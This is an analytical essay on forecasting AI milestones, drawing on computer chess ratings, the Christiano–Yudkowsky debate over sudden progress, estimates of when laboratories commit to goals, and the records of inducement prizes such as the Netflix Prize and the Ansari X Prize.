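Chess programmers had rivals, rewards and a common way to measure progress for decades. North American programs met in tournaments from 1970 to 1994. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Regan explains that designers had few chances to play top humans and so needed to forecast their machines' strength on the human rating scale. David Levy, an international master, bet in 1968 that no computer would beat him in a match by 1978, and won the bet. The Fredkin Prize, established in 1980, offered $100,000 for the first computer to beat a world champion. It also offered smaller awards along the way. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, the students who built the chess machine Deep Thought received $10,000 in 1989 for bringing it to international master level.

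Progress under these conditions was steady. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts chess programs at a rating of about 800, the level of a human beginner, in 1957. By 2006 they had gained an average of 43 points a year, and the program Rybka reached 2,902, above Garry Kasparov's best of 2,851. The best program in 2020 was rated 3,558, an average gain of 47 points a year since 2006. The 1957 figure comes from an unsourced chart, so the early average is approximate.

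The better-documented ratings start in 1984, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association began measuring programs against each other on standard hardware. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* (2020) finds only one notable departure from the trend, in 2008, when ratings jumped by about four years' worth of progress. That year the association moved some programs to much faster computers, just as a strong new version of Rybka came out. Two other rating lists that hadn't changed their hardware also jumped, though by less. The difference between their rise and the Swedish list's was close to the 120 points that the average program on the Swedish list gained. So the new software and the new hardware each produced part of the jump, and a forecaster who looked only at the Swedish ratings could not have separated their effects.

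Effort grew even where progress was smooth. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* attributes at least half of the improvement in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration to computing power, which grew by 38 to 145% a year across these fields after 1990. The chess trend was reliable partly because its inputs grew steadily.

IBM's Deep Blue is a less clear case. In 1984, specialists at a computing conference still disagreed about whether a machine would ever beat the best human at chess. Then Deep Thought and another university machine beat grandmasters, and by 1989 the goal seemed within reach. According to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*, IBM took it on for the recognition a win would bring. Its team of three first planned to build a machine with 1,000 special chess processors by 1992, but this proved too ambitious. The version that beat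 Kasparov in May 1997 had 480. The Los Angeles Times' *IBM Deep Blue Team Gets $100,000 Prize* reports that Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane shared the Fredkin Prize that year.

Deep Blue's win over Kasparov in 1997 did not affect the Swedish ratings, because those lists covered programs on standard hardware. Programs on the lists passed the highest human rating nine years later. Programs on commercially available computers had already drawn matches with leading players in 2002 and 2003, which would put the gap nearer five or six years. Winning one match is also easier than having the higher rating. Still, a forecaster who extended the smooth desktop trend to predict when a computer would beat the world champion would have been late by at least five years. Someone who followed the special-purpose machines from Belle through Deep Thought would have been much less surprised.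 Many developers were already competing in computer chess, but IBM's hardware budget was larger than the one behind the desktop trend.

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports an estimate that a modern program, Stockfish 8, would play at Kasparov's level on a personal computer from 1994, without needing a supercomputer. This suggests that programmers in 1997 lacked good methods as much as speed. But running an old and a modern program on the same computer does not equalise the work done beforehand. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* points out that large computers produced some of the knowledge that modern chess programs rely on.

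### Whether effort makes progress smooth

In his debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano gives a general explanation for cases like chess. When improving on some measure is valuable, people start working on it while results are still mediocre. They find the easy improvements early, and each new system replaces one that was only slightly worse. By the time a capability is important, heavy investment has used up most of the room for improvement. On this view, large jumps should occur mainly on measures that few people care about, or when a large organisation enters a small field.

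Christiano allows for jumps elsewhere. Asked about new algorithms, he guessed that big jumps provide around 10% of progress, on a logarithmic scale, on problems people care about, and a smaller share the more they care. He thought that even in areas with few researchers and little money, someone usually finds a decent algorithm early and later gains come slowly. One exception he mentioned is when a user needs 90% of the best possible result and a new method raises the guarantee from 87% to 92%. This small improvement crosses the user's threshold.

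His questioner was thinking of sorting algorithms, where a better idea can change how fast the work grows as the list gets longer. The questioner eventually conceded that performance advances more smoothly than ideas do, because turning an idea into results takes money, labour and more ideas.

Yudkowsky doubts that investment arrives so reliably. People may not recognise an important idea until it works, and a crude version may be of so little use that nobody pays to improve it. A key advance could then come abruptly even in a field that many people care about. One argument for his view is that humans are a short evolutionary distance from other apes yet build cities and space probes, so a small change in the design of a mind may enormously change what it can do. Another is that intelligence may depend on a single simple method, so whoever finds it would make most of the progress at once.

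AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* finds both arguments weak. It argues that evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, and that human success may owe more to sharing knowledge through language than to cleverer individuals. It adds that few of the many simple things people have invented caused a jump. The point about evolution is also about effort, because if nothing was pushing apes towards engineering, a jump there is little evidence about measures that thousands of researchers are trying to improve.

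Nuclear weapons are better evidence for Yudkowsky. Armies had wanted stronger explosives for centuries, yet the record still jumped by thousands of years' worth of progress. A defender of Christiano can answer that the bombs did not clearly deliver more explosive power per dollar, and that this measure was closer to what buyers cared about. That answer is somewhat persuasive, but it also shows how easily either side can pick a favorable measure after the fact.

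The two men mostly agree about neglected measures but disagree about contested ones. AI Impacts did not settle that disagreement, and it listed as an open question whether jumps become rarer as more effort goes directly into a trend. Answering it would require yearly estimates of the effort behind each trend, and the study has no such data. AI Impacts also considers past effort when it discusses AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for playing several board games. It asks whether anyone had previously tried to improve a single system's ability to play many games, and it would treat a jump as stronger evidence about future AI progress if they had.

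Language-model training has since provided a partial test on a heavily contested measure, how efficiently models use training compute. In experiments, most of the innovations tested gave small gains, which together came to less than a tenfold improvement and less than 10% of the total estimated for the largest scale considered. The two exceptions were the switch to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both became more valuable as training runs grew. These results partly support each side. A few ideas mattered far more than the rest, as Yudkowsky would expect, but their full benefit arrived only as laboratories paid for larger runs, which spread the gains over years. The two men's forecasts of when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad provide a more direct comparison.

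A forecaster can use the check without settling the argument. Both views support giving a wide range of dates for a neglected measure and paying close attention to who might enter. The trend deserves more weight when the measure is contested, with some allowance for a jump. The Swedish chess ratings contain one jump in 34 years, equal to about four years of progress, which suggests a chance of roughly 3% a year. That is a single series on standard hardware, so the allowance should be larger where someone could use much more powerful hardware.

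## Judging whether a well-resourced team will commit

A neglected measure can stay neglected for decades, because headroom turns into faster progress only when somebody decides to use it. A forecaster therefore has to estimate when a team will start as well as how fast it would go. The commitment rate expresses this as the chance per year that a well-resourced team takes on a goal that none is yet pursuing. If the rate stays at *c*, the chance that some team commits within *n* years is

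1 − (1 − *c*)^*n*

At 9% a year this comes to 38% over five years, and the average wait is about eleven years.

### Estimating the rate

Forecasters need a test for whether a team has committed, just as they need one for the milestone. For Go in 2015, ten full-time researchers would have been a sensible threshold. For goals that a general-purpose model might reach, a threshold in dollars works better than a headcount, since a laboratory may only need to apply an existing system to the problem and pay for the computing.

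A forecaster can then estimate a rough rate by counting. Suppose a forecaster takes a list of 20 neglected goals drawn up four years ago and finds that teams have since taken on six of them. The other 14 have gone four years each without a team, and the six went two years on average, which makes 68 years in total. Six commitments in 68 years is about 9% a year. The list has to be old, because one drawn up today would include goals that are famous only because a laboratory went after them.

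The rate also changes over time, and it has probably risen lately. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic together had $100 billion in annualised revenue by July 2026. Superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting tournaments) had expected $90 billion at the end of the year. A project that would have strained a laboratory's budget in 2020 may now be a minor expense.

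Falling costs also let smaller teams compete, so a forecaster who watches only large companies can miss the team that reaches a milestone. In 2022, DeepMind introduced a program for Stratego, a board game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces. But the program that beat four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer, by 15 games to one with four draws, came from researchers at four American universities working on a modest budget, according to Slashdot's *AI Has Finally Learned To Play Stratego* (2026).

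### Signs that a team is about to start

Hiring and computing power are the most convincing signs because they cost money, but outsiders see little of either. Job advertisements and the names on recent papers give some idea of hiring. In Go, the clue was that DeepMind employed David Silver and Aja Huang, who both already knew computer Go well.

Outsiders can sometimes see how a company allocates computing power when it gives some away. Caltech planned a "Mathathon" for October 30, 2026, at which participants would prompt language models to solve open research problems, using $2 million in AI credits from Anthropic and OpenAI. The credits show interest in mathematics, but they equal about ten minutes of the two companies' combined revenue at the July rate. An allocation's share of the budget matters more than its dollar amount. Early in 2026, METR described a much larger shift, in which laboratories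 were giving a growing share of their compute to reinforcement learning. This was a commitment to the whole class of goals for which a computer can calculate a reward.

Stating a goal takes little effort, so stated goals deserve less weight unless funding follows. Feng-hsiung Hsu wrote in 2007 of a possible full-scale project to beat the best Go players, but apparently no such project followed. Company leaders' predictions have been more useful lately. Todd compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that these leaders were only slightly too optimistic. A reader who took "in six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done well. The predictions may have been useful partly because leaders know what their own staff are working on.

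A team and its rivals can see from early partial results that more effort would probably succeed. An OpenAI model came second of twelve at the 2025 final of AtCoder, a programming contest in which entrants had ten hours to find the best approximate solution to a hard problem. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* puts the winner's lead at about 9.5%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* reports that OpenAI's system beat every human there the following year. A forecaster who saw the 2025 result should have expected OpenAI to return. The amount of concentrated effort behind the win is harder to judge, because OpenAI has stressed that it didn't train its systems specifically for each competition.

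The same contests show AI companies competing with each other. At the 2025 world finals of the ICPC, a university programming competition, OpenAI's system solved all twelve problems and Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold-medal level. Rivalry makes companies more likely to commit because each has to consider what it loses if another gets there first. It also makes several attempts more likely, so a milestone may still be reached if the first attempt fails.

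Prestige can attract a team even when there is nothing to sell, as it did when IBM took on chess. In mathematics, the *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, whose signatories include Peter Scholze, accuses AI companies of "an arms race to declare themselves the first to prove prominent open conjectures". It describes mathematics as an advertising opportunity for them and says that new results appear on social media every week. The signatories were trying to stop an event and had no inside view of the companies' motives, but the frequent announcements were public, and a forecaster could have inferred from them that teams were often committing to famous conjectures.

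Commercial value is a steadier incentive than prestige. Companies pay for programming help, so a laboratory that improves its models' programming earns money whether or not it wins a contest, while a program that plays Stratego earns little.

The remaining sign is that a computer can check success. A laboratory can then use reinforcement learning to train a model for the goal: the model makes many attempts, a program scores them, and training strengthens whatever scored well. This suits programming contests, where a program scores each entry, and mathematics problems whose proofs software can check. Automatic checking makes the goal easier to pursue, so teams are more likely to commit and more likely to succeed. The check must also be fast and hard to fool, since training may need millions of attempts.

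A famous goal attracts rivals, and rivals make public statements, so those three signs may amount to one piece of evidence. How much weight each sign deserves is also guesswork, because nobody seems to have systematically checked such signs against the projects that followed. A cautious forecaster might double or triple the counted rate when several independent signs are present, and reserve near-certainty for cases where a team has visibly begun work.

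### The selection problem

Nearly everything known about concentrated effort comes from goals that teams chose for themselves. NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game*, which describes a paper by Julian Togelius and colleagues, points out that most famous successes in game-playing rely on systems finely tuned to a single game. The people who tuned those systems also picked the games. Teams prefer goals that already look reachable, so their record overstates what the same effort would achieve on other goals.

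Suppose some goals are ready, meaning that existing methods would probably work with more effort, while others still need a missing idea. Well-resourced teams succeed at 70% of the ready goals they attempt and 10% of the unready ones. If 80% of attempted goals are ready, the success rate is

0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58%

Now suppose that only 25% of the goals nobody has tried are ready. If a wealthy patron assigned equally good teams to these goals at random, they would succeed at

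0.25 × 70% + 0.75 × 10% = 25%

The teams are no worse than before. Someone who expected the 58% success rate to hold across the untried goals would overestimate the rate for those goals by more than a factor of two.

Secrecy makes the known record look even better. DeepMind told almost nobody about its match with Fan Hui until it had won. If every success becomes public but half of the failures stay hidden, the 58% success rate would look like 73%, because every 100 attempts would leave 58 successes among 79 known attempts.

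One reply is that selection also makes commitment informative. A laboratory usually knows more than outsiders about what its methods can do, so its decision to start is evidence that the goal is ready. In the example, if a team is twelve times as likely to choose a ready goal as an unready one, the probability that its chosen goal is ready rises from 25% to 80% (from odds of 1 to 3 to odds of 4 to 1). When such a team announces that it will attempt one of the untried goals, the forecast for that goal should rise from 25% to 58%. If teams are only three times as likely to choose a ready goal, perhaps because they choose partly for publicity, half of their chosen goals are ready, so the forecast should rise to 40%.

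I would be a mistake, then, to multiply the commitment rate by the 25%.

The 25% chance of success applies to goals picked at random, but laboratories choose their goals more selectively. Suppose that in a given year teams take on 24% of the ready goals and 2% of the unready ones. If nothing else is known about an untried goal, the chance that a team takes it on this year is 7.5%, and the chance that the team then succeeds is 58%, so the chance of both is about 4.4%. Using 25% instead of 58% would give about 1.9%, less than half as much.

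If a year passes with no word of a team taking on the goal, the chance that the goal is ready also falls, from 25% to about 21%. The drop should be smaller where laboratories often work in secret.

### What the question leaves to the laboratory

Two forecasters can agree about the technology and still give different dates if only one of them is asked a question that depends on whether a laboratory decides to try. For example, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and that estimate has to allow for the possibility that nobody tries.

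Respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI were told to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to work on a task. For the survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked 2,778 researchers when each of 39 tasks would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". They collected about 250 estimates per task.

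The date a task becomes feasible should therefore come before the date it is achieved, sometimes by years. If a task becomes feasible in 2028 and the commitment rate is 20% a year, the average wait for a team is five years, so the expected date is around 2033 plus up to a year of work. For a goal that several laboratories are already pursuing, the two dates are almost the same.

Survey answers about whether a milestone is feasible may well include an unstated guess about whether anyone will pursue it. Grace and colleagues asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and when every occupation could be fully automated. Respondents gave even odds by 2047 for the first and 2116 for the second, though both questions were about feasibility. One explanation they suggest is that some respondents took the second question to require actual adoption, contrary to its wording.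 Answers also depended heavily on framing. Asking for a probability by a given year, instead of a year for a given probability, doubled the forecast time to the first milestone from 17 years to 34.

Feasibility is also hard to judge afterwards. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline on the 57 Atari games researchers usually test. In *Atari early*, Grace considered whether this settled a 2016 survey question about all Atari games. She reasoned that researchers had chosen most of the 57 at random and that a good laboratory could handle the remaining games within a year, so she concluded that the task was more likely than not feasible. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander later graded the same survey by what had happened and listed the Atari milestone as unmet. Grading this way counts every goal that nobody attempted as a failed forecast, even if a laboratory could have reached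 it.

A third wording avoids some of this by specifying the effort: "If a team spends at least $10 million on this goal by the end of 2027, will it succeed by the end of 2029?" The question can be cancelled if no team qualifies. Selection still affects the answer, because the forecaster should assume that the team chose the goal rather than being assigned it by a patron.

### Angry Birds

In the video game Angry Birds, players use a slingshot to fire birds at structures and destroy the pigs inside. Researchers have held an annual contest for programs that play it since 2012. The contest's long-term aim is a program that plays new levels better than the best humans, which the 2016 survey also used as a milestone. The median respondent gave this a 50% chance of being feasible by 2020. According to Alexander, it was the only one of 32 milestones on which the experts missed at 90% confidence,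 and a new panel in 2022 expected it sooner than any other task.

Other forecasts did no better. Seventy people on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 60% chance that a program would win the 2017 contest against humans (*Will AI defeat human in the 2017 Angry Birds challenge?*, 2016), but none did. The contest's organisers, Renz, Ge and colleagues, later asked in *AI meets Angry Birds* (2019) whether 2019 would be the year a program won.

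Respondents to the same survey gave the Atari milestone a 50% chance of being reached by 2026, six years later than Angry Birds, but by Grace's reading DeepMind reached it in 2020. DeepMind had worked on Atari for years, while the teams in the Angry Birds competition were much smaller. *AI Birds* (Wolter, Haase and Kirsch, 2023) describes BamBirds, a three-time winner that the University of Bamberg developed largely through student projects and theses. In the 2021 final, a copy of the 2019 BamBirds with one changed setting beat the newer version, which suggests that the leading program was improving slowly.

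Wolter and colleagues, however, blame the difficulty of the problem rather than a lack of interest. Structures collapse almost chaotically, so small errors in a simulation grow quickly. In 2016, a rival that relied on physical simulation beat BamBirds 470,940 points to 280,390 in the quarter-final, but lost 288,720 to 451,250 on the harder levels of the final. Machine learning did worse, with the best learning-based agent, trained on about 115,000 game situations, solving three of eight levels in the 2017 quarter-final. At the end of 2022, *Angry AI Birds* (2022) quoted the organisers as saying that no deep-learning agent had ever reached a semi-final.

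More money would reduce some of that difficulty. The contest software runs in real time and hides the game's physics, so a small team can't gather training data quickly. At two minutes a level, one copy of the game would need almost four years to play a million levels. A laboratory that ran a thousand copies, if the software allowed it, would need about a day and a half. More data might not have been enough, but no large team appears to have tested this.

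No well-resourced team tried, and they had little reason to. The game has little commercial value, beating it would bring less prestige than beating Go, and the only rivals were small teams with weak early results. Its scoring is automatic but slow. The only extra incentive was an unusual one, Grace's survey, which she noticed the contest's website citing as pressure to do better.

More recent tests have measured general models on the game without training them for it. In *DeepPHY*, Xu, Bu and colleagues (2025) gave physics puzzles to 17 models that take both images and text. The puzzles included 34 Angry Birds levels, where the model had to choose the angle and power of each shot. Even the best models, which are now more than a year old, struggled to turn what they knew about physics into precise control.

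Metaculus' *AI agents vs Portal 2* (2024) lists a related question on superhuman play, for which the community forecast once stood at January 31, 2026. That date has passed, and no published result appears to show a program beating the best human players. Late-2026 models may be unable to do it, or nobody may have seriously tried with them. A forecaster could reasonably assign a high probability to a large laboratory succeeding within a year if it tried, and a much lower probability to any laboratory trying.

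## What inducement prizes show

A sponsor who wants someone to pursue a neglected goal can offer money for reaching it. The Hamilton Project's *Prizes for Technological Innovation* (2023) distinguishes such inducement prizes from recognition prizes like the Nobel, which reward past work. It argues that companies do too little research because inventors keep only a small part of the value they create. A prize increases the inventor's share, so an attempt becomes worthwhile when

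chance of winning × (purse + other gains from winning) > cost of the attempt

The other gains may be publicity, customers or a technology the entrant can sell, and they are often worth more than the purse.

Prizes are also unusually good evidence about concentrated effort because both the offer and the win are public and dated. Outsiders learned of DeepMind's work on Go only when the team had nearly finished. The record of a prize shows how long success took after the offer, but not how long it would have taken without one.

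### Prizes for flight

In 1913, according to Skift's *The Battle for the Future of Airlines Is Still Being Fought* (2017), the Daily Mail, a British newspaper, set out to encourage transatlantic flight. It offered £10,000 for the first non-stop crossing and suspended the contest during the First World War. John Alcock and Arthur Brown won in June 1919, six years after the offer, though the contest had been open for only about two of those years.

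AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) calculated that the flight was 351 years ahead of the trend. The lead was so large because no aircraft could make a non-stop crossing until it had a range of some 1,600 miles, and the first one that could fly that far was about four times as fast as the liners. The Wright brothers' aircraft of 1903 flew only hundreds of feet, but its speed of about 30 miles per hour was roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. With enough range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships.

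The prize probably did little to improve the aircraft, since Alcock and Brown flew a modified wartime bomber, but it gave several crews a reason to try within months of the war's end. A forecaster could have inferred from aircraft range that an Atlantic crossing was becoming feasible, and from the prize that somebody would soon attempt it.

The British industrialist Henry Kremer waited much longer for a winner. In 1959 he offered £5,000 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a figure of eight around two markers half a mile apart. The designer and pilot had to be British. A team from Southampton University got an aircraft off the ground in 1961, but it never completed the course. After 14 years without a winner, Kremer raised the purse to £50,000 and opened the contest to all nationalities. Paul MacCready's Gossamer Condor won four years later, in August 1977. The larger purse may have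 helped, but MacCready was American and could not have entered under the old rules, so the change in eligibility may have mattered as much as the money.

The Ansari X Prize has better records of what entrants spent. In May 1996 the X Prize Foundation offered $10 million to the first private team to send a spacecraft able to carry three people to a height of 100 kilometres twice within two weeks. SpaceShipOne won in October 2004. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) puts the 26 teams' combined spending at more than $100 million, while Scientific American quotes an estimate of a little over $60 million. Entrants therefore spent six to ten dollars for each dollar of prize money, a ratio known as leverage. Paul Allen spent $20 million backing the winning project alone.

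At the higher estimate, the average team spent about $3.8 million. If the 26 teams were equally matched, each team's chance at the purse was worth about $385,000, a tenth of the average spending. The teams must have expected other gains or overrated their chances. SpaceShipOne's developers wanted to make spaceflight cheap and hoped to build a space tourism business, so they might have spent much of the money even without the prize. Leverage includes all the spending that accompanied a prize, but the prize probably caused only part of it.

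No team won the Google Lunar X Prize. In September 2007 Google and the same foundation offered $30 million in prizes, including $20 million for the first private team to land on the Moon, travel 500 metres across it and send back video. More than two dozen teams entered, and the organisers extended the deadline at least three times, according to Air & Space's *And the Google Lunar XPRIZE Goes to… No One*. The offer expired on March 31, 2018 with five finalists left. XPRIZE, as the foundation now calls itself, said it had expected a winner by then and blamed fundraising, technical and regulatory difficulties. SpaceNews reports that SpaceIL, the Israeli finalist, was still seeking $30 million in December 2017, as much as the total prize money. Its lander crashed on the Moon in April 2019.

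A bigger prize had attracted even less activity. In December 2003 the hotel owner Robert Bigelow announced $50 million for a private American spacecraft that could carry five people into orbit and fly again within 60 days. The offer expired in January 2010 without a test flight. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, then director of the Congressional Budget Office, had told a House subcommittee in 2004 that prizes for risky and expensive goals must be very large. Bigelow's prize was five times the Ansari prize, but reaching orbit is far harder than a brief trip to 100 kilometres.

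### The Netflix Prize

The Netflix Prize left a dated series of scores between the offer and the win, so a forecaster can test extrapolation on it. In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented DVDs by post, offered $1 million for a program that predicted customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system, Cinematch. It released about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, and withheld another 2.8 million for contestants to predict. Feuerverger, He and Khatri (2012), in *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*, describe the scoring, which used the root mean squared error:

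error = √(average of (predicted rating − actual rating)²)

Predicting each film's average rating gave an error of about 1.05. Cinematch's error was 0.9525, and the target was 0.8572. Contestants therefore had to improve on Cinematch by about as much as Cinematch improved on the averages. Netflix used half of the withheld ratings for a public leaderboard and the other half as a held-out test, keeping the scores on that half secret until the end so that contestants could not tune their programs to it.

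Within three weeks, the best of more than 10,000 teams was almost halfway to the target (KDnuggets, *Poll Results*, 2006). *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009) and *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks* (Sill, 2010), accounts from two of the leading teams, report later scores.

| Date | Best improvement on Cinematch (leaderboard) |
|---|---|
| October 21, 2006 | 4.67% |
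| Mid-November 2006 | 5% |
| July 29, 2007 | 7.8% |
| October 1, 2007 | 8.43% |
| October 2008 | 9.44% |
| March 2009 | 9.64% |
| June 26, 2009 | 10.05% |

The easy gains came from methods that contestants shared. One contestant, who called himself Simon Funk, published a technique that describes each customer and each film with a list of numbers learned from the ratings. To predict a rating, the program multiplies each of the customer's numbers by the film's matching number and adds the results. Later improvements came mostly from blending many models that made different mistakes. The leading entry of October 2007, by Bell and two colleagues at AT&T, combined 107 sets of predictions.

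Extending the Netflix Prize's first year of progress in a straight line predicts a win more than a year too early. The best score had improved by 8.43 points in that year, so the remaining 1.57 points needed to reach the 10% target should have taken 1.57 ÷ 8.43 = 0.19 years, putting the win in December 2007. Leaving out the rapid gains of the first six weeks lowers the rate to 3.9 points a year but moves the predicted date only to February 2008. A team passed 10% on June 26, 2009.

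A curve that flattens does better. If each doubling of the time since the start adds the same number of points, the scores after 19 days and 364 days imply 0.88 points per doubling, and reaching 10% would take about 1,250 days, until March 2010. A good curve is easy to pick after seeing the result, but the slowdown was already visible in the first year.

KDnuggets, a data mining newsletter, also asked its readers when someone would reach 10%. In both November 2006 and November 2007, about a third of respondents said nobody ever would. The poll results below are medians of the remaining respondents' answers.

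| Forecast of the date for 10% | Predicted date | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' poll, November 2006 | March–April 2007 | about 27 months early |
| Line through the whole first year | December 2007 | 19 months early |
| Line from mid-November 2006 to October 2007 | February 2008 | 16 months early |
| Readers' poll, November 2007 | July–September 2008 | about 10 months early |
| Line through the second year | April 2009 | 2 months early |
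| Equal gain per doubling of time | March 2010 | 8 months late |

The medians look worse because they leave out respondents who answered "never". KDnuggets' *Netflix Grand Prize* (2007) pointed out that counting those answers as 2009 or later would move the first poll's median into 2008, still at least six months early. The second poll's respondents knew that the leader had only about 1.5 points to go, and KDnuggets' *Poll Results* (2007) called their median very reasonable. The respondents seem to have underestimated how much harder the last points would be. The best teams were still working hard in the second year, but progress fell to about one point, an eighth of the first year's.

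The second-year line did well partly by luck, because progress slowed further and then jumped. Between October 2008 and March 2009 the leaders gained about 0.04 points a month, a pace that would have reached 10% around the end of 2009. In June 2009 Bell's team, which had already joined with two Austrian graduate students, merged with another leading team, two men from Quebec who had full-time jobs and no formal training in machine learning. The Quebec pair had noticed that customers who rate dozens of films in one day are mostly rating films they saw long ago, and that some films get higher ratings then than right after viewing. The combined team passed the 10% threshold about six months earlier than the winter's pace implied.

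Rivals then had a month to respond. Sill's team had been recruiting strangers by promising them a share of the prize worth about $7,000 for each 0.0001 they took off the error. It merged with another coalition to form a group of 30. Both sides finished with an error of 0.8567 on the held-out test, and Netflix paid Bell's side because it had submitted 20 minutes earlier.

These jumps came from teams merging and blending their models. Each team already had models that the others lacked, so nobody needed a larger budget. The leaderboard showed only the teams' separate scores, but forecasters had some warning, because mergers had also changed the standings in the last two days before Netflix awarded a smaller yearly prize in 2007.

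The prize might easily have gone unclaimed. Feuerverger and colleagues think a 10% improvement is close to the best anyone could achieve with these data, because people rate films inconsistently. Only five weeks into the competition, KDnuggets' *Progress in Netflix Prize Competition* (2006) listed such a limit as one possible reason for the slowdown. If Netflix had asked for 12%, the first-year scores could have looked the same, and the same teams might have worked for years without winning.

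### A century of agricultural prizes

Individual cases can't show whether a prize caused the effort that followed. Brunt and colleagues tested this using the records of the Royal Agricultural Society of England, which held competitions for farm machinery at its annual shows. The society announced each prize a year ahead, and its engineers tested the entries, for example by running harvesters on working farms. Inventors entered 15,032 inventions between 1839 and 1939, and the society made 1,986 awards.

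The researchers sorted the inventions into 12 types of technology, counted how many inventors entered each competition, and matched the types to more than 900,000 British patents. For each type, they compared years with more or larger prizes against years with fewer or smaller ones, allowing for long-run trends and for whatever affected all types in a given year.

The patent estimates from 1856 to 1872 are the most trustworthy. In those years, the society rotated prizes among three groups of machinery on a schedule fixed in 1855, so it could not shift them toward fields where inventors had recently become busy, as it might have done in other years.

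| Change in the prizes on offer | Entrants, 1839–1939 | Patents, 1856–1872 |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as much prize money | +7% | less than +1% |
| One more medal of any kind | +12% | +8% |
| One more gold medal | +53% | +12 to 16% |

An additional medal was also associated with 18% more patents that their owners later paid £50 to renew, a rough sign that the inventions were valuable. But the society often offered money and gold medals together, and the gold medal's effect on entrants over the whole century is no longer statistically significant once the estimate controls for the money. The prizes also had no detectable effect on patents over that period.

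The number of prizes affected entry more than their size did. Doubling the number while keeping the average value constant brought 23% more entrants, while a higher average value brought slightly fewer. A typical cash prize covered about a third of the price of one winning machine. Manufacturers entered anyway, probably because the society's approval helped them sell their machines.

Prizes might also have moved inventors from one kind of machine to another without increasing the total. The 2011 working paper found no sign that prizes made inventors switch, and said that redirected effort could not explain the increase. The published version, *Inducement prizes and innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2012), concluded more cautiously that redirected effort could explain only part of the increase. Whether effort is new or redirected matters less to someone forecasting one milestone than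 to a government that wants more innovation overall, because a team that drops other work to chase a prize still brings the milestone closer. Inventors may also have delayed their patents to match the shows, which would make the prizes look more effective than they were.

The economic historian Zorina Khan is more sceptical. In *Prestige and Profit*, she studied several thousand prizes that the Royal Society of Arts offered between 1750 and 1850. Inventors whose work had market value usually took out patents and ignored the prizes. The society had at first refused to reward patented inventions, so these inventors had to choose between a patent and a prize. The agricultural society allowed both, which may explain much of the difference between the two studies. There is little other evidence. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, reviewed the literature and found only one study, by Brunt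 and colleagues, that established a causal effect of inducement prizes on patents.

Khan's inventors have a modern parallel in AI. In November 2023 the trading firm XTX Markets announced the AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, which offered $5 million for the first openly shared model to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025, but their models were unreleased and therefore ineligible, so they can't have been working for the prize money. A forecaster who followed only the contest's entrants would have missed the first two teams to reach the standard.

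### Turning prize records into rates

The prizes below, including the Fredkin Prize for computer chess, were open for anywhere from three to 18 years.

| Prize | Offered | Purse | Outcome | Years open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily Mail, Atlantic flight | 1913 | £10,000 | won 1919 | 6 |
| Orteig, New York–Paris flight | 1919 | $25,000 | won 1927 | 8 |
| Kremer, human-powered flight | 1959 | £5,000, later £50,000 | won 1977 | 18 |
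| Fredkin, chess | 1980 | $100,000 | won 1997 | 17 |
| Ansari X, suborbital flight | 1996 | $10 million | won 2004 | 8 |
| America's Space Prize, orbital flight | 2003 | $50 million | expired 2010 | 6 |
| Netflix, film ratings | 2006 | $1 million | won 2009 | 3 |
| Google Lunar X, Moon landing | 2007 | $30 million | expired 2018 | 10.5 |

The median wait for the six winners was eight years, but some prizes take far longer to win. The British government offered £20,000 in 1714 for a way to measure longitude at sea, and John Harrison did not solve the problem until the 1750s.

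The eight prizes in the table, including the two that went unclaimed, produced six wins in about 77 years of open offers. That is 8% a year, or a 33% chance of a win within five years. Leaving out the two unclaimed prizes would overstate the rate at 10% a year and the five-year chance at 41%. Even 8% may be too high, because people forget failed prizes more easily than successful ones. If the table is missing one failure for each it includes, and those stayed open just as long, the rate falls to about 6.5% a year and the five-year chance to 28%. Eight famous prizes are a poor sample, so these figures are only a starting point for forecasting a new prize when nothing else is known about it.

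The agricultural society's records are less affected by this problem because they list the medals it offered as well as those it awarded. It announced 16 gold medals and awarded 13, which suggests that about a fifth went unclaimed. The true share may be higher, since the judges could also award medals the society had not announced. Some failures were only temporary. In 1877 the judges withheld a gold medal for a machine to bind sheaves of corn because no entry worked well enough, but a year later they gave it to an improved version of one they had rejected.

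These are rates of winning, so they combine the chance that a capable team enters with the chance that it succeeds, and the two can differ widely. The Netflix prize had thousands of teams within three weeks because almost anyone with a laptop could compete, but winning took time because the problem was hard. The Moon prize also had entrants, but they could not raise enough money to finish. When a new prize is announced, a forecaster can raise the commitment rate sharply if an attempt is cheap or if winning would bring customers and prestige. If an attempt costs several times the purse and brings little else, the announcement alone should barely change the forecast.

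Sponsors, like laboratories, also choose their goals, and they usually want somebody to win. The success rate of prizes is therefore weak evidence about goals that no sponsor thought worth a prize.

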